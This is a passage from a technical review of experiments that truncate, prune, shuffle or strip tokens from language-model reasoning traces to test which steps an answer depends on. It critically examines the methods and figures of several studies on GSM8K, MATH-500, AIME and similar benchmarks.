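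The answer margin can also grow while the probability stays nearly flat. With two candidate answers, a small rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.998 increases the margin from 3.9 to 6.2. Rechecking after the boundary could therefore make an answer harder to overturn while barely affecting the measured confidence. Scalena and colleagues allow for a similar possibility when they warn that the later text may still help calibrate the model's confidence.

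### Measuring the loss in probability

Counting flips misses damage that weakens an answer without changing it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measured how much less probable the original answer becomes when they remove step i and everything after it:

loss at step i = log p(answer | full trace) − log p(answer | steps before i)

For Qwen3-8B, the average loss over all the steps was 3.47 on GSM8K, which makes the answer about 32 times less probable. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was 0.15. The type of answer accounts for some of this difference. A model that loses all its information about a yes-or-no question can still guess, so the probability of its answer may fall only from nearly 1 to about a half, a loss of 0.69. The probability of a numerical answer can fall much further. But 0.15 is well below 0.69, so the model usually still favored the same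 answer after the trace was cut.

Swaroop and colleagues mainly aimed to make models depend more on what they write. They fine-tuned three models on traces in which an irrelevant fact had replaced a step and made the original answer less likely. Afterwards, cutting the trace caused a larger loss for every model on all three sets of problems. For Qwen3-8B on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the loss rose from 1.93 to 3.95. The researchers count this as an improvement, since reasoning that the answer depends on is a better guide to how the model reached it. They report no significant change in accuracy, although Mistral-7B's score fell from 50% to 41% on GSM8K and rose from 77% to 84% on StrategyQA. Fragility under trimming therefore depends partly on training.

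Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a measure close to the answer margin. They put an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and compared the new margin m′ with the original margin m:

relative loss = 100 × (m − m′)/|m|

They divide both margins by a constant meant to make different models comparable, but the constant cancels in this ratio. If the original margin is positive, a loss of 100 reduces it to zero and a larger loss is a flip. On GSM8K, the average loss was about 96 for DeepSeek-Coder, 97 for Llama 3.1 and 61 for Gemma 2. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma. The negative loss means that the correct answer's lead grew when the trace was damaged and cut.

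Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest average loss the reasoning horizon. They place it at 70 to 85% of the trace and suggest that developers could prune the steps after it. Their table gives weaker support for this. The horizon falls in that range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task, based on the step counts listed there. For two models on PrOntoQA, it is the last of sixteen steps, so there are no later steps to prune.

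The late peak is also surprising for a test that cuts traces, because a later cut removes less text. The inserted error may explain it. Near the end of an arithmetic trace, a wrong number may be the last thing the model reads before it answers, and the model can copy that number or use it in the final sum. If so, the horizon shows where a mistake does the most harm, which need not be where the useful reasoning ends. A small loss is also ambiguous, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because it may mean that the model relied little on the damaged step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

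### When the answer appears in writing

A model may settle on an answer at a different point from when it writes the answer down. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared these points in nine open models on seven sets of problems. They used the logit lens, which turns the activity inside a model's layers into probabilities for the next token. At each step, they counted the model as committed if the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the trace so far.

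The two signs agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied mostly with the task, from over 90% for some models on general-knowledge questions to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the internal probability had already settled but the model kept writing.

A threshold of 0.3 is low for some of these tasks. On a question with two options, a model with no idea of the answer would give each a probability of about 0.5 and count as committed from the start. Li, Yang and colleagues found that the average hardly changed for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, but no threshold in that range solves the problem for two-option questions. They also read the internal state in other ways, and the results mostly agreed with the logit lens. That supports the readings, but a model can favor the correct answer early without having firmly decided on it.

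They then cut traces at the steps that seemed to follow commitment, and accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same traces at random steps. They take this as evidence that the text after commitment carries little of the reasoning. Part of the difference would be expected anyway, because a random cut is more likely to fall before the model has settled on an answer. The result also does not show that trimmed traces did better than full ones, because they only compared two kinds of cut.

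### Stopping early, and when trimming helps

If so much of a trace is unnecessary, stopping the model early should save money. But the experimenters found most of the harmless cuts in hindsight, by comparing each forced answer with the correct or final one. Stopping a deployed model early requires a rule that works without that information.

Simple stopping rules do badly on hard problems. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two successive steps mentioned the same final number. This cut the words on MATH-500 by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often repeats an intermediate number before its last calculation. Liu and Wang forced an answer after each sentence and stopped when the same answer came up several times in a row. For QwQ-32B on MATH-500, this saved 77% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 98% to 59%. Evidently, a model can give the same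 wrong answer after several successive sentences before it reaches the right one.

Rules that use the model's internal activity do better. Liu and Wang trained a small network to predict from QwQ's internal activity when its answer had settled. It saved 32% of the tokens on MATH-500, with accuracy at 93%, and 44% on GSM8K, where accuracy hardly changed. Scalena and colleagues trained a similar detector to recognise the commitment boundary. On MATH-500, it kept 89% of gpt-oss-20b's accuracy while saving 39% of the tokens. Requiring five positive signals in a row raised the accuracy kept to 98% but reduced the saving to 26%.

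Stopping a trace early sometimes gives a better answer than letting it finish. A model may reach the right answer halfway through, then switch to a wrong one after further reasoning. Measured by the answer margin, the correct answer is ahead in the middle of the trace and behind at the end, so deleting the later steps restores the correct answer.

Liu and Wang found signs on NaturalQuestions that further reasoning can make answers worse. Stopping once the answer repeated raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 50.4% to 54.4%, and in some of the traces they read, a model had revised a correct answer. All five of their models also improved on these questions when asked to reason briefly. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same effect on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, where their model scored 71% with no trace and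 66% with one.

Most of the experiments above could not have detected such cases. Zhai and colleagues kept only traces that ended in the right answer, as did Ye and colleagues, but a trace in which the model abandons a right answer ends in a wrong one. Finding these cases would require cutting up the wrong traces as well, and some of the right answers found that way would again be luck. With 50 cuts and a 2% chance of a lucky right answer at each, 64% of wrong traces would give the right answer at one or more cuts even if the model had never been close to solving the problem.

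The evidence would be stronger if the right answer led by a wide margin at several successive cuts. If it appeared at only one cut, or led only narrowly, the model's answer may never have been stable.

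## Experiments that remove individual steps

Cutting off the end of a trace removes all the later steps at once, so it can't show whether the answer needed any one of them. Zhai and colleagues therefore also ran a leave-one-out test on a sample of their correct traces, and called a step critical if deleting it made the answer wrong.

| Model | Critical steps, GSM8K | Share | Critical steps, MATH-500 | Share |
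|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 698 | 0% | 62 of 743 | 8.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 38 of 1,240 | 3% | 3 of 2,604 | 0.1% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 11 of 248 | 4.4% | 7 of 1,416 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 76 of 856 | 8.9% | 8 of 3,744 | 0.2% |

For every model, more than 90% of the steps could be removed individually without changing the answer. But the share of traces that keep their answer whichever step is removed may be much lower. Qwen3's GSM8K traces average 16 steps, and 8.9% of these are critical, meaning that removing one changes the answer. That is about three critical steps for every two traces. Its MATH-500 traces average 62 steps, but there is only about one critical step for every eight traces. Critical steps may also cluster. If the right answer is only slightly more likely than the alternatives in one trace, removing almost any step there could change the answer, while other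 traces have no critical steps.

Another test by Zhai and colleagues may explain why critical steps are so rare in long traces. From 120 correct MATH-500 traces per model, they kept pieces of equal length taken from the beginning, the middle, the end or random positions. QwQ always answered correctly from the last 5% of a trace, and DeepSeek-R1 did so at least 96% of the time from end pieces of every length. Opening pieces did much worse, as the previous section described, and middle and random pieces fell in between. The end of a trace usually states the answer, so the model can copy it. Deleting one step from a complete trace nearly always leaves such a statement somewhere, since a long trace can contain several.

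Zhai and colleagues also report that more than 90% of steps were dispensable at each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, and that critical steps were not concentrated at the hardest level. The second finding rests on little data, since QwQ, R1-Distill-7B and Qwen3 had only 18 critical steps between them across the five levels. DeepSeek-R1 had 62. If these were 8.3% of all its steps and no level exceeded 10%, the levels where they occurred must contain at least 83% of the steps tested.

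Zhai and colleagues also don't make clear which model gave the answers. They refer in one place to a judge, their word for the separate reader GPT-4o mini, but elsewhere describe using the reasoning model's own forced-answer prompt, with a note that one step was missing. The choice could matter a good deal, since the two readers gave very different results for Qwen3's traces in the cutting experiment.

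### Deleting steps until none can go

Single deletions can't show how much of a trace can be removed in total, so Chowdhury and Manocha used the greedy search described earlier. In each round, it tests deleting each remaining step, then makes the least harmful deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. A trace of T steps needs at most T tests in the first round, T − 1 in the second and so on, for a total of at most T(T + 1)/2. The maximum number of tests therefore grows with the square of the trace's length, from 55 for ten steps to 5,050 for a hundred.

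The result is locally irreducible, meaning that removing any single remaining step changes the answer, but it may not be the smallest core. Suppose the last line of the pencil trace read "408 + 468 = 876". A search that deleted this line first would end with two lines, one for the pencils and one for the pens. Removing either would then change the answer, although the deleted line alone would have been enough to preserve it.

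Chowdhury and Manocha ran the search on four models and six sets of problems, four of them mathematical. On average, the search removed 46% of the steps, and 86% of the answers stayed the same. That 86% includes answers that were wrong both before and after trimming, so many of the unchanged answers on a set as hard as AIME may be wrong.

The traces were also short. Chowdhury and Manocha prompted the models to number their steps, and the traces averaged about ten, even on AIME, where a reasoning model's trace can run to many thousands of tokens. One of the four models, GPT-5, normally reasons in a hidden trace before it replies, and the steps removed from its output belonged to the explanation it wrote afterwards. The 46% therefore describes brief written solutions, and the long traces in the previous section may behave differently.

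### Why the search did not retain every answer

Chowdhury and Manocha prove that a search that makes only harmless deletions should retain every answer, assuming the full trace reproduces the answer. Yet retention ranged from 96% for GPT-5 on GSM8K to 76% for the smallest model on GPQA. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains the shortfall.

One possible explanation is the variation between runs mentioned earlier. A deletion that ruins the answer half the time still has an even chance of passing a single check. The search makes dozens of checks per trace, so some harmful deletions will pass, and the loss appears only when someone retests the finished core.

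The full trace may also fail to reproduce the answer reliably. When Chowdhury and Manocha gave one model's traces to other models, those models matched the original answer 88% of the time with the full trace, 85% with the core and 64% with a random selection of the same length. An 86% retention rate might therefore be close to what the same models would achieve with the full trace, but the study did not test this.

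The worked examples raise a different doubt. One is to find 2x if x + 5 = 12. The trace has four steps, the last of which states that 2x is 14, and the reported core contains two of them. But any of the four models could surely answer this question without a trace, so a search that continued until no more steps could be removed should have removed all four. Perhaps the examples are only illustrations. If they are real output, the search stopped sooner than the description implies, and more than 46% may be removable.

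A core is also not a list of the steps that the answer needs. The cores average about five steps out of ten. If the answer needed exactly those five, a random selection of half the steps would contain all of them once in 252 tries. In fact, random removal of half the steps retained 47% of answers, and 59% on GSM8K, where lucky guesses are rare. So either many other selections also work, or the model can often fill in missing steps.

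### A score that combines necessity and sufficiency

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of 16 models, including several closed ones. They asked each model to reason step by step, then split its reply into sentences. They tested each sentence twice, once by removing it and keeping the rest, and once by keeping only that sentence. The question stayed in the prompt both times.

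They define necessity as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, which differs from the loss in log probability that Chowdhury and Manocha use. Sufficiency is the share of steps that give the same answer alone. The score is

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

In the paper's example, removing either of two steps from a six-step trace flips the answer, so necessity is 2/6, or 0.33. One step is enough by itself, so sufficiency is 1/6, or 0.17. The score is 0.33 × (1 − 0.17), or about 0.28. It would be 0 if no deletion changed the answer or if every step were enough alone, and 1 if every step were necessary and none were sufficient.

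The table gives results for seven of the models on SST-2, a set of film reviews to label positive or negative, and on GSM8K.

| Model | SST-2 necessity | SST-2 sufficiency | SST-2 score | GSM8K necessity | GSM8K sufficiency | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.00 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 0.01 | 4.8% | 88.7% | 0.01 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 0.03 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.00 |
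| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 0.15 | 28.4% | 70.5% | 0.08 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.00 | 15.7% | 83.1% | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.22 | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 0.87 | 87.5% | 1.7% | 0.86 |

Results for the same model also varied between tasks. Kimi's necessity was 1% on GSM8K but 39% on AG News, where the model sorts news items into four topics. o4-mini's necessity was between 74% and 88% on five tasks but only 24% on medical exam questions. Claude's necessity was at most 15% on all six tasks.

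Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes individual steps matter, and they call the reasoning of most other models decorative. A later section discusses whether reasoning is decorative just because the answer survives deletions. The claim about training also has problems. Two of the three models they list as trained with reinforcement learning are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which learned by imitating R1's output. The argument is also partly circular, because they classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training based on how it behaved in the tests, when its developer had not disclosed how it was trained.

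### What a high score can hide

Even with perfect measurements, a high score wouldn't distinguish a well-supported answer from a barely correct one. Suppose the right answer has a margin of only 0.4 and each of five steps contributes 0.5. Removing any step flips the answer, and no step is enough alone, so the score is 1. In case C from the earlier table, the margin was 6 and one step contributed 7. That step is the only necessary one and the only one sufficient alone, so the score is just 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, even though this answer really does depend on a particular step.

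The measurements also look unreliable where the scores are highest. When o4-mini saw a film review and one sentence of its reasoning, it matched its earlier answer 1.6% of the time, while guessing would have matched it about half the time. Either the model nearly always switched to the opposite label, or the program that reads the replies often failed to find an answer. A missing answer would presumably count as a changed one, which would raise necessity and lower sufficiency. Shuffling the sentences also appeared to change o4-mini's answer in 91% of the SST-2 tests. The model reasons in hidden text before it replies, so a tight limit on its output could have left many replies empty.

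Kimi's results show similar signs. It scored between 0 and 3% when asked to label reviews without reasoning, again on a question with two options. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model cannot answer without its steps. But a model that guessed would still be right about half the time, so missing or unreadable replies are a more likely explanation. Basu and Chakraborty had already found one such fault, a mistake in the program that read the AG News answers. It gave Claude a necessity of 73%, which fell to 3.5% once they corrected it.

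The results are also hard to reconcile with the leave-one-out test above. Basu and Chakraborty found that 91% of single deletions changed R1-Distill-32B's answer on GSM8K. Zhai and colleagues, also using GSM8K, found that 4.4% did for the 7-billion-parameter version and none of 698 did for the full DeepSeek-R1. The two teams divided the text differently and may have removed steps from different parts of the output. But Zhai and colleagues' prompt also closed the reasoning and opened the answer box for the model, which makes a missing answer less likely. Before anyone relies on the high scores, the experiment should be rerun with missing answers counted separately.

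Low necessity scores are less vulnerable to this error, because missing answers would raise them. But GPT-5.4's 98% sufficiency on SST-2 is weak evidence about its steps, because the model could read the review and label it without reasoning.

Basu and Chakraborty also argue that duplicated reasoning can't explain low necessity, but they misread their own inequality. They say that a model with k separate routes to the answer has a necessity of at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. The inequality implies at most 1,000 routes, and two complete routes would be enough to make deleting any one step harmless.

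### Searching after the answer statements are gone

The search by Nikankin and colleagues avoids several of these issues. They tested five open models on MATH-500 and HARP, a larger set of competition problems, and kept only problems that a model nearly always failed without reasoning. Their necessity requirement applies to the whole trace, so every remaining trace contains something the model needed.

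Next they removed the steps that give the answer away. A step was a shortcut if it met any of three conditions:

- it produced the right answer by itself in at least four of five tries
- it contained the right answer in a box
- it announced an answer or result after an opening such as "Thus" or "So".

They then kept the shortest opening part of the trace that was still sufficient, which removes any rechecking after the answer. The shortened traces are a better test of which steps matter, though they come from a selected group. In the pencil example, the line "408 + 468 = 876" would count as a shortcut, and the trace would stay in the study only if the model could do that sum unaided. Traces drop out if their last calculation is hard and appears only once.

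Besides four correct forced answers out of five, Nikankin and colleagues require the selection to read like something the model would plausibly write. They measure this with perplexity, which is low when each token is easy to predict from the text before it. If P is the perplexity of a piece of text given the question, then

attainability = 1 − (P(selection) − P(full trace)) / (P(bare answer) − P(full trace))

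Suppose the full trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer 12 and the selection 4. Attainability is then 1 − 2/10, or 0.8, which is the lowest value accepted. This rule excludes selections that are very unlikely under the model. A step can therefore stay in the core because removing it made the answer wrong, or only because removing it made the text too unlikely.

Nikankin and colleagues used gradients to decide which steps to remove first. Gradients measure how much a tiny change in the input for an earlier step would change the probabilities of the tokens in a later one. They worked backwards from the last step and kept the steps with the most direct or indirect influence. They then tried removing the remaining steps one by one, starting with the least influential, and undid any removal that made the selection fail either threshold. For comparison, they also ran the search with the steps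 in random order and in an order chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro after it read the trace.

| Order of removal | Size of core, HARP | Size of core, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 23–28% | 18–31% |
| Random | 24–32% | 22–33% |
| Gemini's ranking | 32–41% | 31–43% |

The ranges cover the five models, and the sizes are shares of the trace that remained after the shortcuts and the later text were removed. Ranking steps by gradients gave the smallest core in nine of the ten comparisons, but the advantage over a random order was only about two to four percentage points. Gemini's ranking always did worse than a random order, so the steps that look important to a capable reader are apparently a poor guide to the ones another model needs.

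All three methods removed more than half the steps, even though the models could not solve these problems without a reasoning trace. An answer can therefore depend on written reasoning and still stay the same when most of it is removed, provided the experimenter checks every removal.

### Predicting which steps matter

Checking every removal is slow, so it would help to predict which steps a model needs. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that takes another model's internal activity as input, to do this. The probe received the activity from every layer, averaged over the tokens of one step, and classified the step as important or removable. Half of the examples were important steps and half were removable, so guessing would score 50%.

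Predictions based on the model's activity at a single step were right 80 to 84% of the time. That activity depends only on the step and the text before it, so the signal must exist before the model writes the steps that will use the result. When the model read a step without the question or the earlier steps, accuracy fell to about 57 to 73% on HARP. Gemini, judging from the text, reached at most 60% even with the full context.

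The probe also worked on the activity of a different model that had processed the same trace. Simple features such as a step's length, position and amount of arithmetic predicted its importance much less well. The researchers tried to sort the important steps by their role in an argument, but reached no clear result.

The accuracy probably overstates the probe's ability somewhat. Its "important" examples were steps in the final core, and its "removable" examples were steps the gradient method had excluded at the start. Steps removed later in the search, which presumably had a middling influence, were left out. Nikankin and colleagues also split the examples by step, so a probe could train on some steps of a trace and be tested on others from the same trace. They also report the best test score reached during training. Since the labels came from gradients, the probe may partly have learned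 to recognise what gradients detect, so they repeated the experiment with other labels to check for this.

The probe also predicts whether a step belongs to one core, not whether deleting it would flip the answer. Nikankin and colleagues note that removing a single step often has no measurable effect, so they search for groups of steps instead. Predicting fragility would require training a probe on which deletions flip the answer.

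### What makes an answer likely to break

Harder problems leave less to remove. Chowdhury and Manocha divided theirs by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Steps removed | Answers retained | Share of necessity in top three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58% | 91% | 78% |
| Medium | 46% | 82% | 66% |
| Hard | 34% | 69% | 55% |

On hard problems, the search removed fewer steps and still lost more answers. This agrees with the cutting experiments, in which models needed a longer opening part on harder problems. The leave-one-out test of Zhai and colleagues showed no such trend, but deleting one step from a long trace that repeats its answer is probably too small a change to reveal one.

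The last column shows how concentrated necessity is. Chowdhury and Manocha calculate the three highest-scoring steps' share of the sum of all positive necessity scores, which was 65% over all six sets of problems. If necessity were spread evenly over a ten-step trace, three steps would have 30%. The overall figure includes GPT-5, but they say likelihood-based necessity is available only for the open models, so it is unclear how they obtained GPT-5's share.

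Necessity is more concentrated on easy problems than on hard ones, so concentration is not the same as fragility. If one of ten steps is essential, a random deletion misses it nine times out of ten, but a search for the most harmful deletion will find it. If five are essential, a random deletion changes the answer half the time. Concentrated necessity therefore makes an answer look robust under random deletion and fragile under targeted deletion. The data loosely fit this pattern. Removing half the steps at random preserved 59% of answers on GSM8K, where the top three steps had 73% of the necessity, and 38% on MATH-500, where they had 64%. But the MATH-500 problems are also harder, which could explain the difference.

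Basu and Chakraborty varied the task by writing reviews with either one clear signal or several conflicting ones, such as praise for the story and criticism of the acting. For three models whose necessity was usually low, deleting a single step changed the answer 3 to 18% of the time with one signal and 28 to 35% with conflicting signals. A small answer margin would produce this difference, since losing one consideration can tip a close decision. For one of the three models, a chain of arithmetic gave higher necessity than conflicting signals did (43% against 30%), although Basu and Chakraborty say that conflicting signals gave these models their highest necessity.

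How the experimenter chooses the deletions can matter as much as the problem. Chowdhury and Manocha's search retained far more answers than random removal, but they made the random deletions without checking the answer. When Nikankin and colleagues checked the answer after each removal, a random order did almost as well as their best ranking. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from undoing harmful deletions, which requires already knowing what the answer should be.

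## What kind of content can be removed

The searches in the previous section treated each step as a single unit. But a step can contain numbers, names, connecting phrases or remarks about what to do next, and removing some of these may affect the answer less than removing others. Several researchers have tested this by deleting single tokens or by stripping a whole class of characters from the trace.

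### Deleting one token at a time

Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, use a greedy search like the one for minimal cores, but on tokens. In each round, the search scores the trace with each remaining token deleted in turn, then makes the deletion that leaves the highest score. Cutting a 250-token trace to 70% of its length requires scoring about 16,000 deletions, so the method suits only short traces.

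They tried two scores. If Q is the question, R the retained reasoning and A the answer, then

answer-only score = log p(A | Q, R)

joint score = log p(R, A | Q)

The answer-only score is high whenever the answer stays probable. The joint score also requires the retained text to be probable.

To see what the search removed, Singh and Hakkani-Tür had GPT-5 mini label every token in 1,000 GSM8K traces by its role. With the joint score, the search removed pronouns and other references early and kept numbers and mathematical symbols longest. It also removed words that describe arithmetic, such as "half" or "total", sooner than average. Grammatical words, names and phrases that announce the next step were removed at roughly the average rate. In a line such as "She sold half of 48, so 48 / 2 = 24", the search would tend to delete "She" early and keep the equation.

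Part of this order may come from the joint score. It is a sum of log-probabilities, so deleting a token that was hard to predict removes a large negative number and raises the score. A pronoun with a probability of 0.1 contributes −2.3, while the last digit of a sum, with a probability of 0.99, contributes only −0.01. Trimming by this score therefore tends to keep digits even if the answer doesn't need them. With the answer-only score, which lacks this bias, symbols were still removed later than average and references early, but the differences were smaller, and several other categories were removed at about the rate expected from random deletion.

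Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker models on the pruned traces and measured how well these students solved new problems. They did not check whether the original model's answers flipped. Students did better with greedily pruned traces than with traces that other methods had cut to the same length, including random deletion and a method based on importance labels from GPT-4. This shows that the pruned text is good for teaching, but not that it preserves the original answer, since a student can learn a method from thousands of examples even if some of them lack a number. The joint score produced better students than the answer-only score, although the answer-only score does more to protect the answer.

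### Removing the predictable steps

Li and colleagues, whose entropy method came up earlier, removed whole steps. The entropy of a token t is

H(t) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

The sum runs over every token w in the model's vocabulary. The entropy of a step is the total for its tokens:

H(step) = Σ H(t)

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If it gives four tokens equal probability, the entropy is 2 bits. A step with ten tokens of the first kind has an entropy of about 0.8 bits, and replacing one of them with a token of the second kind raises it to about 2.7. The total also grows with the length of the step, so thirty near-certain tokens add up to about 2.4 bits. Li and colleagues suggest dividing by the number of tokens to correct for this, though their description of the pruning procedure uses the total.

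The information a step adds about the answer, given all the other steps, provably cannot exceed the step's entropy. But this measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could infer, and a predictable step can still matter to a model with limited computation. Suppose a trace contains 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, followed by 340 + 68 = 408. The last line is almost certain given the other two, so its entropy is close to zero, and an unlimited reader would lose nothing without it. A model that has to answer in a few passes would have to do the addition itself, and if that is too much, deleting the line changes its answer.

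In the test on 50 problems described earlier, removing steps at random began to lower accuracy once about 40% were gone. Removing more than 40% of the highest-entropy steps made the model do worse than it did with no trace at all.

The results on larger sets of questions are harder to interpret. The table gives QwQ-32B's accuracy after the lowest-entropy steps were removed. The last two rows cover exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

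| Questions | Full trace | 80% of steps removed | 90% of steps removed | No trace | Tokens saved at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.9% | 18% |
| MATH-500 | 92.4% | 91.8% | 91.0% | 88.5% | 33% |
| AIME 2024 | 79.1% | 74.1% | 70.4% | 62.1% | 55% |
| AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 65.5% | 66.7% | 56.7% | 43% |
| College medicine | 86.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 84.3% | 15% |
| High school history | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 1% |

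On GSM8K and the two exams, QwQ did nearly as well without a trace as with one, so trimming could hardly lower its scores. AIME 2024 is a better test because the full trace added 17 percentage points there. The trimmed trace kept 12 of them.

An accuracy of 62% on AIME without a trace is surprisingly high, since He and colleagues found that erasing the trace lowered accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME by at least 52 points. This is probably because Li and colleagues only closed the reasoning and let the model reply. A reasoning model usually writes out a solution then, so it could redo missing calculations before answering. If so, these results overstate how often answers would survive if the model had to give them immediately.

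### Why the unit of deletion matters

Li and colleagues also tried deleting individual tokens with the lowest entropy, wherever they appeared. Accuracy fell sharply once they removed 20% of the tokens, whereas removing whole steps did no harm up to about 40%. They argue that deleting scattered tokens breaks up steps that the model needs.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, point to a more specific cause, the loss of mathematical tokens. They pruned traces in several ways and trained students on the results. With a target of deleting 30% of the tokens, pruning by entropy removed about twice as many mathematical tokens as LLMLingua-2, a model trained to recognise dispensable words, which mostly deleted function words such as "the". Under heavy pruning, entropy produced students that were much worse at mathematics, but most of the gap disappeared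 when Lyu and colleagues protected mathematical tokens from deletion. The experiment changed only this protection, so it gives stronger evidence that mathematical tokens matter than the order in which a search deletes them does. But it measures students' accuracy, so it has the same limitation as Singh and Hakkani-Tür's work.

When whole steps were removed, the choice of method made little difference to how good the students were, even though the methods kept largely unrelated sets of steps. This suggests that many steps are interchangeable. Lyu and colleagues instead credit a shared backbone of important steps that every method keeps, but their own figures don't support that. When entropy and LLMLingua-2 each removed a tenth of the steps, 75% of the steps kept by at least one method were kept by both. When each removed half, the overlap was 36%. Two unrelated random choices would give about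 82% and 33%. Interchangeable steps would also help explain why, in the later study mentioned above, high-entropy sentences did no better than random ones with the same number of tokens.

### Does it help to mark the gap?

Li and colleagues replaced the removed steps with their usual marker for a skipped step, a generic mask, or the words "and then", or deleted them without a replacement. With 80% of the steps removed, accuracy was 74% under all four methods, the same as with the full trace. With 90% removed, accuracy was 70% with the marker or "and then", and 68% with the mask or deletion.

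They conclude that signaling an omission is critical when most of the trace has been removed. But this comparison used the same 50 problems, so the two-percentage-point difference amounts to one problem. The result at 80% is more useful because it shows that the benefit of removing low-entropy steps does not depend on the marker.

### Traces without prose or order

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. They removed all the letters from finished traces, masked the numbers, put the lines in random order and inserted false answers. Their main tests used 30 problems from AIME 2025, with ten traces per problem from each of three models. After each edit, they forced the model to answer with the words "Thus, the answer is". In the control run with no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of the problems when it could write freely and none when it had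 to answer at once.

Shuffling the lines lowered accuracy on AIME by less than half a percentage point for all three models. When every word in the trace was in random order, accuracy was still between 62% and 90%, depending on the model. Such a trace has no argument to follow, so the model must be picking out the answer, or numbers close to it, from the shuffled words. Shuffling tokens instead of words lowered accuracy to between 1% and 16%.

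For gpt-oss-120b, Chen and colleagues also removed all the letters. Accuracy fell only from 91.3% to 90.0%, and was still 83.3% when they shuffled the lines as well. But the text still contained the correct answer, which appears seven times in the one trace they print in full. When they deleted the answer too, accuracy fell to 46.7%.

They ran a similar set of tests in which they covered characters with a mask instead of deleting them. These show how much the stated answer was hiding:

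| Change to the trace | Accuracy, answer visible | Accuracy, answer masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 73.3% |
| Lines shuffled | 90.9% | 71.3% |
| Letters masked | 96.0% | 68.1% |
| Letters masked and lines shuffled | 90.6% | 51.8% |

When the answer is visible, masking the letters and shuffling the lines together lowers the score by less than one point. When the answer is masked, each change alone lowers the score by 2 to 5 points, but both together lower it by more than 21. Apparently, either the words or the order of the lines is enough for the model to interpret the numbers.

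Removing the prose from a trace lowers accuracy only slightly when the question is present, partly because the question already states what the problem is about. With the answer masked and the question present, Chen and colleagues found that masking the letters lowered accuracy from 73% to 68%. When they also removed the question, masking the letters lowered accuracy from 64% to 19%.

Masking every digit reduced accuracy to zero. AIME answers are whole numbers, so this masks the answer as well as the working, and the fair comparison is with 73% rather than 91%. The apparent gain from 91% to 96% when letters were masked may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues calculate their margins of error as if they had 300 separate problems, but they had ten traces for each of 30 problems, and traces for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

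### Whether false answers mislead the model

A model given a trace with shuffled lines might choose the number that appears most often as its answer. To test this, Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence giving the answer as 123, repeating it up to three times as often as the correct answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% for intact traces and fell from 90.9% to 86.3% for shuffled ones.

This rules out simple counting. Chen and colleagues suggest that the calculations in the trace jointly point to the correct answer and suppress false ones. That may be true, but 123 is easy to dismiss because nothing in the working leads to it. A harder test would be to insert a faulty calculation containing a common mistake, along with the wrong answer it produces.

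### Reading an answer is not producing one

All of these tests measure how well a model can extract an answer from a finished trace. They do not show that it could have generated the trace with the lines in a different order or the words left out, because the model originally generated each line with the earlier ones in context. Chen and colleagues accept this limit, though they hope their results will lead to models that generate parts of their reasoning in parallel.

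Text that helps the model reason can also become unnecessary later. A planning sentence may determine which method the model tries, but deleting it after the calculation has been written may not change the answer.

Lyu and colleagues found that structure matters more when a student model has to learn from a trace. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten traces with different amounts of rewriting, from cutting unnecessary words to replacing the whole solution with a fixed template. In mathematics, students did worse the more the rewriting disrupted the original steps. A model may therefore be able to read the answer from a rearranged trace that would be poor training material for solving other problems.

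### One missing number

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues report a case in which losing a single number seems to have ruined an answer. The case comes from LightThinker, a system that compresses a trace while the model is still writing it. After each passage of reasoning, the model condenses it into the internal activity of a few special tokens, discards the original text, and continues from the question and those tokens.

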